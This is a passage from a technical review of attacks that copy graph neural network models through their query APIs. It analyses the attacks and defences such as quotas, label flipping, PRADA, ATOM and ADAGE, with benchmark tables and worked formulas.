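Zhao and colleagues had much less success with CEGA on Computers, where it reached 36% fidelity with 687 queries (standard deviation 25 points) and 54% with all 13,752. They attribute this to the graph's many links per node, which they think upset the ranking by centrality. But Wang and colleagues reached 90.8% on the same graph with 200 queries (standard deviation 0.4), so the links cannot be the whole explanation. The unstable target that Zhao and colleagues trained on this graph probably matters more.

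### Building most of the copy without queries

Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, designed an attack for services that set a strict quota and return only hard labels. They split the surrogate into an encoder, which produces the embeddings, and a much smaller classifier on top. The attacker obtains the encoder without querying the target.

For inductive services, the attacker uses an untrained encoder with random weights. This can work well because even with random weights, a GNN averages over neighbourhoods and gives similar vectors to nodes with similar features and surroundings. Podhajski and colleagues cite earlier research in which a classifier on top of an untrained encoder reached 93.7% accuracy on CoauthorPhysics, against 95.7% with a trained one, but only 69.3% against 82.3% on Cora. For transductive services, the attacker therefore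 trains the encoder on its own copy of the graph, with a self-supervised method that needs no labels.

The attacker starts using its query quota only at this point. It groups the vectors of all its nodes into as many clusters as it has queries, using the standard K-means algorithm, and queries the node nearest the centre of each cluster. It then trains the classifier on the answers.

Podhajski and colleagues tested the attack on eight datasets. Five were inductive: the two coauthor graphs, Photo, Reddit (forum posts) and WikiCS (Wikipedia articles). The targets were five-layer GraphSAGE models, the surrogates were GCNs, and the quota was 100 queries. The table gives fidelity in percent.

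| Graph | Untrained encoder, chosen queries | Untrained encoder, random queries | Whole GNN trained on random queries | Data-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 82.7 | 77.0 | 47.0 | 19.5 |
| CoauthorCS | 79.2 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 27.1 |
| CoauthorPhysics | 92.7 | 87.8 | 91.1 | 54.9 |
| Photo | 89.8 | 87.8 | 83.3 | 24.9 |
| WikiCS | 73.6 | 71.4 | 71.0 | 40.8 |

The target model for CoauthorPhysics had trained on 40% of the graph, about 13,800 labelled nodes. With 100 answers, the surrogate agreed with the target on 92.7% of test nodes and classified 91.2% correctly, against 96.0% for the target. It made more than twice as many mistakes as the target, which could matter to a thief who wants to sell a copied fraud detector. Podhajski and colleagues estimate that the best earlier method needed about 5,000 queries, and richer outputs such as embeddings, to reach similar accuracy.

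The other three datasets were the citation graphs Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, in the transductive setting, with a quota of ten queries. On Cora this is barely more than one query per class. The GAT target classified 80.6% of Cora's test nodes correctly. A GCN surrogate classified 64.3% correctly and agreed with the target on 69.6%, while a GCN trained from scratch on ten random answers agreed on 39%. On CiteSeer the surrogate's accuracy was 67.3%, three points below the target's.

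All of this assumes that the attacker holds plenty of unlabelled data similar to the target's. Podhajski and colleagues drew the attacker's and the target's data from the same dataset. When they simulated a mismatch on CoauthorPhysics, a 50% change to the node features lowered the surrogate's accuracy only from 90.0% to 88.5%, but removing all edges lowered it to 77.3%.

A quota does seem to work against attackers with no data at all. The method of Zhuang and colleagues normally sends 25,000 nodes or more, and it mostly failed with 100 (last column of the table). But in the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, data-free surrogates of the Cora target classified 76% to 77% of test nodes correctly at a budget of 135. The two groups may count the nodes of generated graphs differently.

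### Flipping a tenth of the labels

Podhajski and colleagues also tested whether a provider could strengthen a tight quota by giving wrong answers on purpose. In their test the service replaces the predicted class with another one, at random, for 10% of queries. Unlike a quota, this lowers the accuracy of everyone's answers, by an amount that is easy to calculate. If the model is right with probability $a$, the service flips a share $p$ of its answers, and there are $k$ classes, then the protected accuracy is

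$$a' = (1-p)\,a + \frac{p\,(1-a)}{k-1}$$

The second term covers the rare cases in which a flip corrects a wrong answer. With seven classes and a model accuracy of 80%, the accuracy users get falls to about 72%, including 0.3 points from this term.

Podhajski and colleagues report how the flips affected the copies but not how they affected users. In the table below, users' accuracy after flipping is calculated from the formula, and the other figures are the paper's measurements, again with 100 queries.

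| Graph | Users' accuracy before (%) | Users' accuracy after (%) | Surrogate accuracy before (%) | Surrogate accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 94.8 | 85.3 | 82.5 | 79.1 |
| CoauthorCS | 93.9 | 84.6 | 78.4 | 77.9 |
| CoauthorPhysics | 96.0 | 86.5 | 91.2 | 90.0 |
| Photo | 93.0 | 83.8 | 86.8 | 82.5 |
| WikiCS | 72.5 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 62.7 |

Users lose about 9 points on average, while the surrogates lose 2.4. On CoauthorPhysics the surrogate ends up more accurate than the service it was copied from. As with noise in embeddings, the errors largely average out in training because the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones. They don't average out for a customer who asks about one account.

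The reported fidelity overstates the defence's effect. On CoauthorPhysics it fell from 92.7% to 84.1%. The surrogate was wrong on 10% of test nodes and the original target on 4%, so the two can disagree on at most 14% of nodes, and their fidelity must be at least 86%. The 84.1% figure makes sense only if Podhajski and colleagues compared the surrogate with the flipped answers. An unchanged surrogate would have scored about 84% on that measure, so the drop is almost entirely due to the flips in the test answers.

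Flipping labels hurts the attacker more when the quota is extremely low, because one wrong label in ten is harder to outweigh. On PubMed, with ten queries, flipping cut the GCN surrogate's accuracy from 67.0% to 57.2%. Users' accuracy would drop somewhat less, from 80% to 73%, although the surrogate's results varied by six or seven points between runs.

A provider that flips labels also has to return the same label whenever a query is repeated. If the service decides at random each time whether to flip, anyone can ask three times and take the majority label, which flipping makes wrong in fewer than 3% of cases. This triples the number of queries. A thief who needs 100 can easily make 300, but a customer with a million accounts may not be able to make three million.

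### How low a cap would have to be

In the results above, fidelity tracks the number of queries per class fairly well. It was about 90% or more on CoauthorPhysics with 20 queries per class and on Photo with 12. On CoauthorCS it was 79% with about 7 per class and 93% with 20. These figures come from different attacks on different targets, so any threshold is rough, but a cap probably has to be below ten queries per class to hinder a well-prepared attacker much. That means fewer than 50 queries in total for CoauthorPhysics and about 70 for Cora. Even that cap may be too high, since the Reddit surrogate reached 83% with two or three queries per class. An attacker with several accounts also gets several quotas.

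Few honest customers could work within such a cap. It would be enough for a librarian classifying a dozen new papers or, if similar limits applied to molecular services, a chemist with a few candidate molecules. But a bank that wanted a risk score for each of its million accounts would need about 27 years at 100 queries a day, while the thief would finish on the first day. On the research graph CoauthorPhysics, a customer who wants a class for every node needs 34,493 answers, about 345 times as many as CEGA needed to copy the model.

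Charging per query has the same problem. At the $3.20 per thousand that Clarifai charged for its image embeddings, a theft that takes 100 queries would cost 32 cents. To raise that to $10,000, the provider would have to charge $100 per query, and the bank would pay $100 million for a single pass. A large fixed fee would work better because the thief would pay as much as the bank, but it would drive away the librarian and the chemist, whom a quota doesn't affect.

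A provider could give everyone a small quota and raise it for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. A bank that needs a million scores would then get them, but the quota would no longer protect the model from the bank or from anyone who gained access to its account.

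## Detecting suspicious patterns of queries

A quota restricts every customer to stop a few attackers. The provider could instead monitor each account's queries and act only against accounts that seem to be copying the model, leaving everyone else with full access and correct answers. The harm to legitimate users then depends on how often the provider mistakes them for attackers. Security researchers first tried this approach on image classifiers, and Zhao and colleagues later adapted three of their methods to graphs.

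### Three methods from image classification

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector for attackers who have only a few real images. The attacker sends those images first, then makes more by altering them slightly. For each new query, PRADA finds the most similar earlier query from the same account that the model put in the same class, and records the distance between them. An honest customer's distances should roughly follow a bell curve, but an attacker's should not, because the altered images lie very close to the originals while the originals lie far from each other.

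The detector uses the Shapiro–Wilk test, which gives a set of numbers a score close to 1 if they fit a bell curve. Distances of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 score 0.99. Three altered images at distance 1 and two fresh ones at distance 10 score 0.68. PRADA flags the account if the score falls below a threshold, which was 0.94 in one of the experiments. (A real detector would wait for far more than five distances.)

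An attacker can hide by adding useless queries that restore the bell curve. For a model that recognises traffic signs, Juuti and colleagues found that 6,680 attack queries needed another 41,160 as cover. This sevenfold increase is a real burden for someone copying an image model, but an attacker who needs 100 answers to copy a GNN would send only about 700 queries at the same ratio.

Some attackers can avoid detection without disguising their queries. According to *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defending image classifiers, PRADA is suited to detecting attacks that mix real images with synthetic ones. An attacker who takes every image from one public collection produces no such mixture. In *ES Attack* (2020), 300,000 synthetic images sent to a digit classifier triggered no PRADA alarms. PRADA also responded too slowly in that test to be practical for a commercial service, and slow responses affect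 legitimate customers as well as attackers.

In 2020, Sanjay Kariyappa and Moinuddin Qureshi published a defence called adaptive misinformation, which judges individual queries rather than accounts. Attackers who lack the owner's training data often send images unlike it, and a classifier tends to be less confident about such images. The service therefore treats low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar input and mixes in the output of a second model trained to be wrong. It returns confident answers almost unchanged. The weakness is that legitimate queries can also produce low confidence. In the four-paper example, the model labelled paper A economics with 73% confidence. If the cut-off were 80%, the customer would receive a mostly wrong answer about an ordinary paper that falls between two subjects.

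Gradient redirection, which Mantas Mazeika, Bo Li and David Forsyth introduced in 2022, exploits the way a surrogate learns. When a surrogate trains on class scores with the cross-entropy loss, each step moves its raw score for class $c$ (the number that goes into the softmax) in proportion to

$$f(v)_c - g(v)_c$$

where $f(v)_c$ is the probability the API returned and $g(v)_c$ is the surrogate's own. If the surrogate is undecided about paper A, at 50% for each subject, the true score of 73% for economics pushes it towards economics by 0.23. If the API returns 53% instead, the push shrinks to 0.03. The customer still sees economics as the top class, but the surrogate learns almost nothing. With many classes, the owner has more room to move probability around and can choose the change that turns the surrogate's training furthest in a harmful direction, using a stand-in surrogate to work out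 which change that is.

An attacker can undo this by keeping only the top class, which turns 53% into 100% and makes the push towards economics 0.5. *D-ADD* gives this as a general reason why perturbations that preserve accuracy offer almost no protection against attackers who train on hard labels.

### Results on graphs

Zhao and colleagues tested each method, at its default settings, as a defence for their small GCN. Each pair below gives the protected model's accuracy, then the fidelity of MEA0, their version of Attack 0 by Wu and colleagues. The attacker could query a quarter of the nodes, or about 680 on Cora.

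| Graph | Accuracy with no defence (%) | PRADA (%) | Adaptive misinformation (%) | Gradient redirection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.4 | 40.2 and 42.4 | 41.0 and 59.2 | 79.8 and 92.9 |
| CiteSeer | 67.8 | 69.3 and 33.5 | 39.8 and 60.3 | 68.4 and 91.6 |
| RomanEmpire | 42.8 | 19.7 and 24.3 | 22.5 and 49.6 | 42.5 and 77.7 |

Gradient redirection did not make the service worse for legitimate users on these graphs, but it did not make the model harder to copy either. The copies' fidelity was the same, to the decimal, as against a service that returns only the top class on five of the ten graphs, and within half a point on the rest. This is probably because MEA0 trains on hard labels, which gradient redirection does not change. But on Cora, a data-free attack that trains on full scores reached 87.1% fidelity against gradient redirection, close to its 89.2% against the label-only service,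 so the method's weakness is not limited to attacks that use hard labels.

Photo is the one graph where gradient redirection seemed to hurt users, with protected accuracy falling from 90.1% to 66.6%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to false alarms on a densely linked graph. A bad training run seems more likely, because the standard deviation across the three seeds was 17.6 points and the defence preserved every label tested in their own check.

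The method had a much larger effect in link prediction on Cora, where MEA0's fidelity fell from 95.3% to 70.9%. Only 28.9% of the candidate links in that test set are real, so a surrogate that always answered "no link" would agree with an accurate service about 71% of the time. The surrogate was probably doing this. But the fidelity of another of Wu's attacks stayed at 94.3%, so an owner could not rely on the effect.

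Adaptive misinformation lowered protected accuracy on all ten graphs, by between 8 points (AmazonRatings) and 44 points (Photo). Zhao and colleagues explain that it corrupts the answers to honest queries that resemble suspicious ones. The method relies on attackers sending unfamiliar inputs, but most attackers in this benchmark query nodes of the same graph that honest customers ask about, so the two groups' queries look almost the same.

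### Why PRADA is free on one graph and ruinous on another

PRADA's results vary strangely across datasets. It appears ideal on CiteSeer, where users lose no accuracy and the surrogate agrees with the service on only a third of nodes. But users lose half their accuracy on Cora, a citation graph of similar size and homophily, and more than half on RomanEmpire.

Zhao and colleagues also score how often each defended service keeps the original label on a set of marked nodes. A service that returns only the top class always scores 100%, so the score appears to measure how many labels a defence leaves unchanged. The ten graphs fall into two groups when this score is compared with the fidelity figures.

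| Graph | Accuracy without PRADA (%) | Accuracy with PRADA (%) | Labels kept (%) | Fidelity of MEA0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.4 | 40.2 | 43.0 | 42.4 |
| CoauthorCS | 87.4 | 75.0 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| CoauthorPhysics | 89.3 | 83.4 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| RomanEmpire | 42.8 | 19.7 | 25.4 | 24.3 |
| CiteSeer | 67.8 | 69.3 | 100 | 33.5 |
| PubMed | 78.0 | 78.0 | 100 | 59.9 |
| Photo | 90.1 | 87.0 | 100 | 64.5 |
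| Computers | 44.6 | 46.0 | 100 | 24.9 |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 37.7 | 37.0 | 100 | 16.1 |
| AmazonRatings | 41.7 | 41.8 | 100 | 33.6 |

On the first four graphs, PRADA changed many of the labels that honest users received, and the surrogate's fidelity is within about a percentage point of the share of labels PRADA left unchanged. We would expect this if the surrogate had copied the undefended model almost perfectly. On Cora, such a copy would agree with the service on the 43% of nodes where the service still gives the model's own answer, and would disagree on most of the others. As with the randomly flipped labels in the experiments by Podhajski and colleagues, the low fidelity probably comes from the corrupted test answers, and the copy may be nearly as good as it would be without the defence. On these graphs, PRADA seems to have damaged the service far more than it hindered the theft.

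On the other six graphs, PRADA left the answers to legitimate users unchanged, so low fidelity could mean that it detected the attacker and returned useless labels. It could also mean that the detector was still raising alarms when Zhao and colleagues compared the surrogate with the service, which would have spoiled the comparison as it did on Cora. Surrogate accuracy would distinguish these explanations, but the benchmark's tables of attacks on defended services report fidelity instead.

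It is unclear why PRADA fires on some graphs and not on others. Zhao and colleagues write that it preserves accuracy on smaller graphs, but Cora, the smallest of the ten, loses accuracy. They attribute the loss on RomanEmpire to its low homophily. Low homophily cannot be the general explanation, since CoauthorPhysics has the highest homophily and still loses six points, while AmazonRatings, with a homophily of 0.45, loses nothing. Neither the number of classes nor the number of links per node separates the graphs where PRADA fires from those where it doesn't.

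The threshold is a more plausible explanation. PRADA compares a score with a fixed threshold, and Zhao and colleagues kept the default setting, although the method was designed for images. A graph whose distances score just above the threshold is unaffected, while one that scores slightly lower triggers repeated alarms. Juuti and colleagues themselves warned that detection depends on correctly capturing what honest queries look like for the particular service.

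The benchmark does not test this realistically, because it measures protected accuracy only on the test nodes. The "honest user" is in effect one customer who asks about a fixed sample of nodes. A bank would more likely ask about linked accounts, and ask again when those accounts change. PRADA's score depends on how similar a customer's queries are, so the fact that it did not reduce protected accuracy on CiteSeer is weak evidence of how it would affect the bank.

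### ATOM, a detector built for graph services

Cheng and colleagues designed ATOM for transductive services, whose graph is fixed. Unlike PRADA, it takes account of where in the graph the queried nodes are. (So do two other defences: ADAGE, which scores a user by how much of the graph they have covered, and GraphRP, which judges single inputs by their structure.)

ATOM turns each query into a vector by averaging the target model's embeddings of the queried node and its neighbours. It then scales the vector by the node's core number, a measure of how well connected its surroundings are. The core number is the largest $k$ for which the node remains after we repeatedly delete every node with fewer than $k$ links left. If B and C are also linked in the four-paper example, A, B and C each have two links within their triangle and a core number of 2, while D, with one link, has a core number of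 1.

With $\bar h$ for the averaged embedding, $k$ for the node's core number and $k_{\max}$ for the highest in the graph, the scaled vector is

$$h = \bar h \cdot S\left(\frac{\ln k}{\ln k_{\max}}\right), \qquad S(x) = 1 + 2\lambda\,\big(\sigma(\lambda x) - 0.5\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much the structure counts. With $\lambda = 1$, a query about D keeps its vector unchanged, and a query about A has its vector multiplied by 1.46. Two accounts that ask about similar papers therefore look different to the detector if one of them keeps choosing papers in densely linked parts of the graph.

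The detector processes an account's vectors in order. At each query, it combines the current vector with the change since the previous one and passes the result to a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a neural network that keeps a running summary of a sequence. The detector then rescales this summary using its previous prediction for the account and labels the account an attacker or a legitimate user.

Cheng and colleagues trained the last step by reinforcement learning. The detector gains reward for a correct label and loses reward for a wrong one, and it loses more for missing an attacker than for flagging an honest user. It loses even more if it gives nearly everyone the same label, because on an imbalanced dataset it could otherwise score well without learning to tell attackers from honest users.

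In their tests, removing the structural scaling lowered the detection score (F1, explained below) from 83.2% to 54.8% on PubMed and from 86.9% to 67.9% on Cora. Replacing their modified GRU with a standard one lowered the score by only six to eight points on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed.

They also try to justify the scaling with a theorem about how much of the graph a set of queries can cover. It caps coverage at the number of nodes in the set times the smallest number of links that any of them has. If the set consists of the queried nodes, this limit is wrong. An account that queries a hub with 100 neighbours and a node with one neighbour covers at least 100 nodes, but the limit would be two. The experiments are much better evidence for the scaling than the theorem is.

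### How well ATOM detects simulated attackers

Cheng and colleagues simulated queries to GNN services because no public records of them were available. The simulated attackers used three algorithms from active learning, the study of which examples are most worth labelling. They knew between 1% and 15% of the graph and had budgets of 35 to 500 queries. The team trained a surrogate on each sequence of answers and classified the sequence by its length and the surrogate's fidelity. A long sequence counted as an attack if its surrogate exceeded 65% fidelity. A sequence counted as legitimate if it was short or its surrogate stayed below 20%.

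The tests covered Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and two small graphs of web pages, Cornell (183 nodes) and Wisconsin (251 nodes). The baselines were a simple neural network, ATOM with other sequence models in place of the GRU, six models built for time series, PRADA, and VarDetect, which learns what normal queries look like and flags accounts that deviate. Recall ($R$) is the share of attackers that a detector catches, precision ($P$) is the share of its alarms that are correct, and F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$.

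| Graph | ATOM, recall (%) | ATOM, F1 (%) | Best baseline, F1 (%) | PRADA, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 90.9 | 81.5 | 75.8 | 19.0 |
| Cornell | 96.2 | 89.7 | 81.8 | 12.3 |
| Cora | 93.7 | 86.9 | 82.2 | 11.2 |
| CiteSeer | 85.7 | 78.9 | 70.1 | 13.6 |
| PubMed | 92.4 | 83.2 | 79.5 | 16.8 |

ATOM had the highest F1 on every graph, four to nine points ahead of the best baseline. PRADA performed very poorly, catching only 13% to 19% of attackers. This is hard to reconcile with the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, where it disrupted every attack on Cora and CiteSeer. If half of the test sequences were attacks, a detector that flagged everybody would have an F1 of 67%. PRADA scored far below that, and several other baselines also fell short.

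ATOM's main practical problem is that it detects attacks too late to prevent the theft. On Cora its F1 was 27% after a quarter of an account's queries, 45% after half, 78% after three quarters and 87% at the end. It beat the baselines on Cora at each stage, but on PubMed VarDetect was ahead until at least the halfway point (49% against ATOM's 35%). An attacker who plans 140 queries would have about 105 answers before ATOM became fairly reliable, and the early answers are the most useful.

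The labels are a deeper problem, because the simulation includes no customers with a purpose of their own. The labelling rule counts a long sequence of queries as an attack if the answers could train a good copy of the model. Many honest sequences could do that too, since even random queries were enough in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. A customer who classifies 300 papers for a library catalogue would have the same material as a thief, and a detector trained on these labels has no basis for telling them apart. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that real query data would be better.

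Training and test sequences also came from the same three algorithms, so the scores do not measure how well ATOM would detect a method absent from its training data. ATOM cannot detect an attacker who sends synthetic graphs to an inductive service, because it needs a fixed graph.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if thieves are rare. Suppose that a service has 10,000 accounts and 1 in 100 belongs to an attacker. A detector that catches 90% of attackers and flags 5% of honest users will flag 90 of the 100 attackers and 495 of the 9,900 honest customers. Only 90 of the 585 flagged accounts, or 15%, belong to attackers. In general, the share of alarms that are correct is

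$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)\,a}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of accounts that belong to attackers, $r$ is the recall and $a$ is the share of honest users that the detector flags. If only 1 account in 1,000 is an attacker, the same detector is right less than 2% of the time. For half of its alarms to be correct at 1 in 100, it could flag no more than 0.9% of honest users.

Cheng and colleagues do not report ATOM's false-alarm rate, but we can estimate it. On Cora, a recall of 93.7% and an F1 of 86.9% imply a precision of about 81%. The team added legitimate sequences to balance the data, so we assume that half of the test sequences were attacks. ATOM would then have flagged about 22% of the legitimate sequences on Cora, and 18% to 32% on the other four graphs. In a service with 10,000 accounts, 100 of them attackers, the Cora detector would flag 94 attackers and about 2,170 honest customers,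 so about 4% of its alarms would be correct. If attacks made up only a fifth of the Cora test sequences, the false-alarm rate would be about 5.5%, and about 15% of the alarms in that service would be correct.

The reward scheme contributes to this, because a detector penalised more for missing an attacker than for making a false accusation will accuse more readily. That is reasonable when half the accounts belong to attackers, but not when nearly all are honest. An owner could reverse the penalties, but recall would fall. Nobody knows what share of accounts on a real GNN service belongs to attackers, so an owner would have to guess it when setting the penalties.

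### What a service can do with a flagged account

The right response to an alarm depends on how often alarms are wrong. In the example with 585 flagged accounts, a service that gives them all wrong answers, as adaptive misinformation does for single queries, deceives 495 honest customers who have no way of noticing. Average accuracy hides this harm. If the model is 80% accurate and flagged customers get only wrong answers, honest users' average accuracy falls by just four points, to 76%, because 95% of them are unaffected. The other 5% get no correct answers, and a bank among them could be freezing the wrong accounts.

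Blocking an account is more honest, because a customer who loses access knows it and can complain, which lets the provider discover its mistake. But for most businesses, cutting off 495 paying customers to stop 90 thieves makes sense only if a stolen model is worth more than all those customers together.

Staff could examine each flagged account before acting. At half an hour per account, 585 reviews would take about 290 hours, or a little over three hours per attacker found. The provider could also run a second test on only the flagged accounts. If that test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 81 attackers and about 25 honest customers flagged, so 77% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Independent mistakes are unlikely, though, because whatever made an honest customer look suspicious the first time, such as sending many varied queries, would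 probably do so again.

Milder responses reduce the harm from false alarms. The provider can slow the account down, ask the customer to prove their identity, or limit them to a small quota until they explain why they need the answers. An honest bank can pass such a check in a day or two. A thief with a false identity may also pass, but has to spend more time and money on each account.

None of these responses takes back the answers that the attacker already has. Someone whose account is blocked after 100 queries can train a surrogate on those 100 answers or continue from another account. They can also split the 100 queries evenly across ten accounts from the start, so that each account produces only a short sequence, which would be labelled legitimate in ATOM's training data. Cheng and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both leave attackers who coordinate several accounts to future work.

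## ADAGE: noise that grows as a user covers more of the graph

ADAGE, the defence that Xu and colleagues compared with fixed noise, measures how much of the graph each account has asked about and distorts the account's answers more as that share grows. An account that stays in a small part of the graph gets nearly correct answers however many queries it sends, while one that asks about the whole graph ends up with random answers. A detector, by contrast, sorts accounts into attackers and honest users, and an honest customer it misclassifies suffers the full penalty.

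The idea is based on an experiment with the ACM graph. Copies trained on queries from all over the graph were more accurate, and agreed with the target model more often, than copies trained on queries about similar papers. Xu and colleagues conclude that a thief who wants the whole model has to ask about many different regions of the graph, while most customers need only one.

### Measuring coverage

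Before launch, the owner divides the training graph into communities, groups of nodes with more links among themselves than to the rest of the graph. Xu and colleagues use the Louvain algorithm, which starts with every node on its own and keeps merging groups that have more links between them than chance would produce. The owner then finds each community's centre by averaging the target's embeddings of its nodes.

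When a query arrives, the service computes the node's embedding, finds the nearest centre and adds that community to the account's record. The account's coverage is

$$\tau = \frac{|I|}{K}$$

where $I$ is the set of communities in the record and $K$ is the number of communities in the graph. Suppose that a service tracks ten communities and a customer asks about five papers, four in one community and one in another. Coverage is 20%, and a thousand more questions about those two communities would leave it there. This is the main advantage over a quota, which would count all thousand.

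For ACM, Xu and colleagues used 300 communities. The target's training graph has only about 605 papers, so each community contains two on average, and coverage is close to a count of dissimilar papers. They chose 300 because it gave the widest gap between the coverage of simulated attackers and simulated users. They set the strength of the noise in a similar way, so their results describe a defence tuned to the attackers and users it would face.

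### What the penalty does to labels and embeddings

If the API returns class scores, ADAGE sometimes swaps the highest score with the score of a randomly chosen class. The probability of a swap is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\eta(1 - 2\tau)}}$$

where $\eta$ sets how abruptly the penalty rises. Xu and colleagues use $\eta = 10$. At 20% coverage the exponent is 6, $e^6$ is about 403, and the service swaps 0.25% of answers. At 50% the exponent is zero and it swaps half of them. At 80% it swaps 99.75%.

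The random class comes from all the classes, including the one the model predicted. When a swap is certain and there are three classes, the API therefore returns each class a third of the time whatever the model predicted, so the returned class carries no information about the prediction. If the service always switched to a different class, an attacker who received "economics" would know that the model had not predicted economics. With only two classes, the attacker would then know the prediction itself.

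For a model with accuracy $a$ and $k$ classes, the accuracy users get is

$$a' = (1-\rho)\,a + \frac{\rho}{k}$$

Embeddings get Gaussian noise instead, with a standard deviation that also depends on coverage. Xu and colleagues took the formula from Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, which describes a similar defence for image encoders:

$$\sigma = \lambda\left(e^{\ln(\alpha/\lambda)\,\tau/\beta} - 1\right)$$

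Here $\alpha$ is the noise the owner wants at coverage $\beta$, and a small $\lambda$ keeps the noise negligible until coverage approaches $\beta$. The ACM settings are $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 40\%$ and $\lambda = 10^{-6}$. At 20% coverage, $\tau/\beta$ is one half, the exponential is 1,000, and $\sigma$ is about 0.001. The noise then grows tenfold with every further 6.7 points of coverage. The table applies both formulas to a three-class model that is right 90% of the time.

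| Coverage (%) | Swapped answers (%) | Accuracy for the user (%) | Noise in embeddings (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 89.9 | 0.001 |
| 30 | 1.8 | 89.0 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 11.9 | 83.2 | 1 |
| 50 | 50 | 61.7 | 32 |
| 60 | 88.1 | 40.1 | 1,000 |
| 80 | 99.75 | 33.5 | 1,000,000 |

In the tests of fixed noise, a standard deviation of 0.05 lowered the results of users and copies by about a point each, and a standard deviation of 5 ruined both. ADAGE's standard deviation rises from 0.05 to 5 as a user's coverage of the graph grows from about 31% to 45%. Xu and colleagues write that the noise reaches its maximum at $\beta$, so they may have capped it there, but the formula has no cap. If the API returns two-dimensional maps, ADAGE adds the noise to the embedding before projecting it.

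### How much worse the copies get

Xu and colleagues tested ADAGE on six graphs against the attacks by Shen and colleagues. They trained the target model on 20% of the nodes, gave the attacker another 30%, of which it queried a quarter, and used the remaining half as the test set. Each simulated user queried one community of the test graph. The table shows the results for GAT models that return class probabilities, with the lowest and highest accuracy among three of these users.

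| Graph | Classes | Attacker's queries | Target's accuracy (%) | Copy, no defence (%) | Copy, ADAGE (%) | Users, ADAGE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 3 | 226 | 90.0 | 88.5 | 36.9 | 87.3 to 88.7 |
| DBLP | 4 | 1,329 | 76.3 | 74.1 | 28.4 | 73.6 to 75.5 |
| PubMed | 3 | 1,479 | 83.1 | 83.8 | 39.6 | 79.3 to 81.7 |
| CiteSeer | 6 | 317 | 81.9 | 80.5 | 30.6 | 80.4 to 81.6 |
| Photo | 8 | 574 | 91.4 | 91.1 | 40.6 | 87.4 to 89.6 |
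| CoauthorPhysics | 5 | 2,587 | 94.2 | 92.8 | 55.2 | 91.5 to 92.7 |

On ACM, the copy's accuracy is close to the 33% that guessing would achieve. Its 55.2% on CoauthorPhysics is little better than always predicting the largest class, which contains about half of that graph's nodes. Users lose one to three points of accuracy on average, but these losses are approximate because they compare accuracy within one community with the undefended model's accuracy on the entire test set, and some communities are easier than others. For one ACM community, Xu and colleagues also measured users' accuracy without the defence. ADAGE reduced it from 89.9% to 88.7% with a GAT, and from 87.3% to 84.2% with a GIN, another common GNN architecture.

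The defence worked as well when the API returned embeddings. The ACM copy of the GAT fell from 87.3% to 32.0%, while users got between 87.3% and 88.9%. Copies with a different architecture from the target's did no better. A second community-finding algorithm gave similar protection, reducing the GAT copy to 39.2%. The defence added only 1.0% to 3.4% to the running time, depending on the architecture, and comparing a query with even 50,000 centres would take less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

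Link prediction gave less consistent results. Each query concerns a pair of nodes, so the owner groups the training graph's links by their embeddings and tracks how many groups an account has covered. On Cora, the GIN copy's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 32.9%, while users got 72.7% to 76.5%, compared with 77.0% without the defence. But a thief who knew a few real links would notice that the copy was usually wrong, and could raise its accuracy to 67.1% by reversing every yes-or-no answer. Replacing answers with uniformly random ones should have left the copy near 50%, so the service probably switched to the opposite answer too often. The GAT copy on Cora scored only 53.0% before any defence, so ADAGE had little to prevent.

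### Who counts as a legitimate user

The small losses in the table depend on the assumption that honest customers stay in one region of the graph. Xu and colleagues cite an advertiser targeting a group of similar people and a fraud team watching one part of a payment network. They call customers with more varied needs rare exceptions, but they have no data on how people use GNN services.

An appendix reports a wider test, in which users of the ACM model asked about up to five communities. Without the defence, the GAT's accuracy is 90.0%.

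| Communities the user asked about | Class probabilities (%) | Embeddings (%) | Maps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 88.7 | 87.9 | 86.6 |
| Three | 88.1 | 86.9 | 85.1 |
| Five | 86.8 | 85.8 | 84.7 |

Users who query five communities lose three to five points. Each test community must be much larger than the 300 communities that the service tracks, because Xu and colleagues say a one-community user covers about 20%, which would be 60 of the 300. If swaps cause the entire 3.3-point loss for class probabilities, the formula implies that five-community users covered about 36%, just below the steep part of the curve. Nobody tested users who covered more.

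Suppose a library wants a class for every paper in a graph like ACM and works through it one community at a time. Under ADAGE's formula, the service would swap half of the answers on average over the first pass, few at the beginning and nearly all at the end, so about 62% of the answers would be correct. If the library repeated the job a year later from the same account, 33% would be correct. The errors would also be hard to spot, because a swapped answer keeps the confidence of the original. In the four-paper example, paper A would come back as biology with 73% confidence instead of economics with 73%.

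Xu and colleagues write that honest users with diverse queries would still suffer much smaller penalties than attackers. The defence cannot ensure this, because the penalty depends only on coverage. An honest customer who needs the whole graph will have higher coverage than an efficient attacker, who needs perhaps a hundred answers.

The assumption was more plausible in the work on image encoders. Dubiński and colleagues protected encoders trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection, and their honest customers wanted embeddings for narrow tasks such as recognising digits or items of clothing. With 50,000 queries, these customers filled less than 30% of the 4,096 regions into which the defence divided the embedding space, while 100,000 varied ImageNet pictures filled about 80%. Customers lost less than a point of accuracy. A GNN that classifies the nodes of one graph is not so much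 broader than its customers' tasks, and a customer may well need predictions for the entire graph. ADAGE is therefore better suited to a foundation model whose many customers each bring a small graph of their own than to the single-graph classifiers on which Xu and colleagues tested it.

### The first hundred answers

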